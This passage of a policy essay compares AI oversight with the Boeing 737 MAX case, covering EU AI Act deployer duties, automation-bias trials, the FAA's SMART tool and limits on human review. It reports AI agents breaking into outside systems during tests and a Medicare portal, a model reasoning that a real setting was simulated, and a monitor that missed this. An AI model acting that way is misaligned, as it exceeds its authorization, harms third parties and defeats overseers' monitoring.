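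In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it and regulators can eventually write sound standards. The MCAS case supports her caution, since the FAA's numerical limits on failures gave false assurance because the ratings relied on weak assumptions about pilots. Precise rules for AI could also give false assurance.

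However, her argument is about what evaluators can honestly certify, and a government can act on a clear warning without a precise failure rate. After the Ethiopian crash, many regulators grounded the MAX before anyone had proved that the two accidents had the same cause. This power to intervene and the independent investigation of accidents are probably the most useful practices for AI to adopt from aviation, and both can work without a type certificate.

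Anthropic prefers to compare METR's team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Banking is the better comparison in one way, because examiners stay while the bank changes and need not wait for a finished product. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change course, and METR does not. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

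## What people who deploy and supervise AI are told and can do

Outside evaluators mostly examine an AI model while its developer still controls it. Later, the people best placed to notice a mistake are those who work with the system, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or an employee watching an AI agent work through a list of tasks. Their position resembles that of the 737 MAX crews, whom Boeing counted on to catch a false activation of MCAS. The crews had switches that stopped MCAS, but they lacked knowledge of the function, practice with its failure, a clear signal and enough time.

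### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its work. According to the German engineering association VDE, the provider builds the means of oversight into the system and the deployer assigns the people who oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page on the deployer's duties, states that these people must have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support."

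| What a supervisor needs | What the MAX crews had before the first crash | What the AI provider must supply | What the deployer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A manual that left out MCAS | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | Staff who are competent and follow the instructions |
| Practice | No session on a false activation | A description of the oversight measures | Training, with no requirement to rehearse failures |
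| A signal | Several alerts, none naming the cause | Tools that help people spot and interpret unusual behavior | Someone to monitor the system |
| Time | Seconds | No fixed amount | "Support," which the Act does not define |
| A way to stop it | Cutout switches | A stop button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state | Staff with the authority to use it |

Boeing's manual would not have met the first of these requirements. Cutting power to the trim motor would not have met the last one either, because it stopped MCAS without returning the stabilizer to a safe position.

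If deployers have reason to think a system is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately. The Lion Air captain on October 28 left the stick shaker and the cutout switches out of his log. Rules like these would have given him and his airline a clearer obligation to report them.

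But a deployer can train its staff only on what the provider discloses, as the airlines that bought the MAX found. The Act also sets no minimum time for a person to review a decision and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. Companies may settle for paperwork. The privacy association IAPP describes teams that cite an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who has authority without showing whether that person understands the system or has time to supervise it.

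Because these duties do not apply yet, there is no record of how regulators will interpret words such as "necessary."

### How well people catch AI errors

The Act requires providers to make supervisors aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, but awareness may not be enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomized trial in Pakistan. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to judge AI answers critically, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

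Half the physicians saw ordinary recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to the other half. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was presumably about 28 points.

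The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. In practice, users would also soon stop trusting a system that was wrong half the time, whereas one that is wrong once in a hundred cases may make them less watchful. Still, these physicians had far better conditions than a MAX crew. They had about 12 minutes for each case, with no shaking or alarms, and they could ignore the advice without penalty. But they had no sign that a particular recommendation was wrong.

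The effort needed to correct an AI's errors also affects how well people catch them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. When they had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. If staff must fill in a form to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, the deployer should expect them to accept too many. Participants who were skeptical of AI also caught errors more reliably than those who favored it.

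### The FAA's air traffic tool

The FAA now supervises an AI system of its own. On September 21, 2026, it began using a tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C. The tool combines about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and recommend schedule changes. On November 10, the agency announced SMART's expansion to all 22 centers that handle traffic between airports.

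*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) explains that FAA specialists in Washington review the SMART tool's output and send recommendations to a command center in Virginia. The command center forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

This makes SMART much less dangerous than MCAS, which moved the stabilizer directly. A bad recommendation would more likely cause a delay or an overloaded sector than a collision, and there is usually time to question it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that it is "always going to be a human that manages the airspace" (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

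Boeing also defended MCAS by pointing to the human in charge. Whether that defense works for SMART depends on what the people involved know. Daleo (2026), in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, reported that the controllers' union had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool, although major airlines did. On October 9, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They had heard from several sources that frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all.

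In the letter's most useful questions, the lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether staff could still reject one after their local managers had accepted it, and whether the FAA recorded such decisions. Without clear answers, each group in the chain could assume that another had checked the advice. The controller at the end may see only the resulting traffic, not the reasoning behind it.

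The lawmakers also pointed out that US government policy classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact." Agencies must test such systems before use, train their operators and arrange an independent review of the risks. They asked whether the FAA had classed SMART as high-impact and requested the documents if it had. On October 13, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FAA had assessed SMART's risks and planned its deployment, and what measures it used to judge the tool.

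Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that the members worried SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information." "Hallucinate" usually describes chatbots that invent facts, and it may not suit a tool that forecasts traffic. Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI." But a wrong forecast can look normal, so the request for a risk assessment makes sense whatever kind of AI the tool contains.

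The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely, but the national expansion came after 50 days. By then, Ryan reported, the FAA credited the tool with 180 reroutings that saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures don't measure mistakes. To judge how well people supervise the tool, the FAA would need to count how often they rejected its advice and how often the advice they accepted turned out badly.

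Democrats wrote again on November 24 and asked for answers by November 30, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. They also mentioned a telecommunications failure that halted departures nationwide on November 13. That failure is a good reason to ask how facilities would manage if they came to depend on SMART and then lost it, though it isn't evidence against the tool.

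### How much one person can review

SMART gives advice slowly enough for people to discuss it. An AI agent, which takes actions as well as recommending them, can work much faster than anyone can check. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent takes *a* actions an hour and a supervisor needs *s* seconds to check each one. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the share that the supervisor can review is

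share = 3,600 ÷ (*a* × *s*), up to a maximum of 100 percent

With 600 actions an hour and 20 seconds for each, the share is 3,600 ÷ 12,000, or 30 percent.

| Actions per hour | 5 seconds each | 20 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 12% | 3% | 1% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the supervisor never rests or does anything else. The supervisor may also miss errors in the actions he reviews. If the supervisor in the 30 percent case picks actions at random and notices seven in ten of the errors in them, he will catch 21 percent of all errors (0.3 × 0.7).

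As the 5-second column shows, a company could claim full human review of 600 actions an hour, but the supervisor would only glance at each one before approving it, and his approval would mean little. It would be better to choose which actions need a person's approval. If 5 percent of the 600 are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting records, the agent can wait for approval before each of those 30. Reviewing them for a full minute each would take half the supervisor's time. This works only if someone has correctly identified the dangerous actions in advance.

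### A test environment that was not isolated

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. That was reasonable only if the test environment was isolated, much as Boeing's use of a single angle-of-attack vane was acceptable only if pilots responded quickly. Anthropic and Boeing each left out other protections because of one assumption they hadn't tested. Checking that the environment was isolated before each test would have been far easier than measuring how airline crews react to a failure.

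The supervisors had enough time, since each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only by searching its records later. It did not find one January incident until August because its first search had missed some of the relevant records. The instructions were wrong, and they also did not specify which systems the exercise covered. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

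In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had regularly described the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward the explanation that the internet was simulated, and that their conduct was reckless. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer evidence that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

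The false instruction explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident in which the same model took unauthorized actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Isolating the test environment would have prevented the four incidents but not corrected the model's behavior.

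The search for further incidents shows why AI developers use AI to supervise AI. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. At five minutes per flagged record, people would have needed about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 years for one full-time employee.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the most serious incident because it wrongly classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of the facts has much the same weakness as MCAS relying on a single angle-of-attack vane. It needs a separate source of information, such as a record of network connections.

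### Late notice to the Australian government

The people who could limit the damage may not use the AI system. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was not OpenAI's customer for this work and had no reason to watch for the agent.

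Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released in parliament. After a review of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after the breach. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

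OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The timeline supports his complaint. The difficulty of finding one incident among billions of runs may excuse much of the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI knew about a weakness that only Services Australia could repair and that other intruders might have found.

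Boeing did not tell airlines for more than a year that the AOA Disagree alert was broken, so they could not dispute Boeing's view that the fault did not affect safety. A company that discovers a problem is poorly placed to judge how urgent it is for others, since it may not know what their systems contain or who depends on them.

The Australian agency could also have responded faster, although it caused little of the delay. An email to a public inbox is a poor way to report that an AI agent has broken into a government system. Developers and governments could agree in advance on a contact who answers at any hour, as airlines and aviation regulators already do for accidents.

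### Pausing, and errors that give no sign

Many AI tasks can be paused while a supervisor investigates a problem, whereas a pilot has to keep flying the aircraft while he reads a manual. An agent can leave a payment unsent overnight, and a doctor can order another test before acting on an AI's diagnosis. Deployers can therefore often give supervisors the time that the MAX crews lacked, although this slows the work. This isn't possible for every task, because software that blocks fraudulent payments or defends a network may have to act within seconds.

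A pause also helps only if something prompts a person to use it. The crew of flight 302 had too many warnings, but they could at least feel from the heavy control column that something was wrong. A wrong diagnosis or faulty software from an AI can look exactly like a correct one, and people may not discover the mistake for months.

Deployers of AI could measure how many errors their supervisors catch by planting known errors, with safeguards to keep them from causing harm. Airport security equipment does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which shows managers how often screeners miss them. After Lion Air 610, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle a false MCAS activation, without having tested a sample of crews. If a deployer plants 100 errors and its staff catch 70, it can slow the system down, add a second reviewer, or stop using the system for work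 in which missing 30 errors in 100 would be unacceptable.
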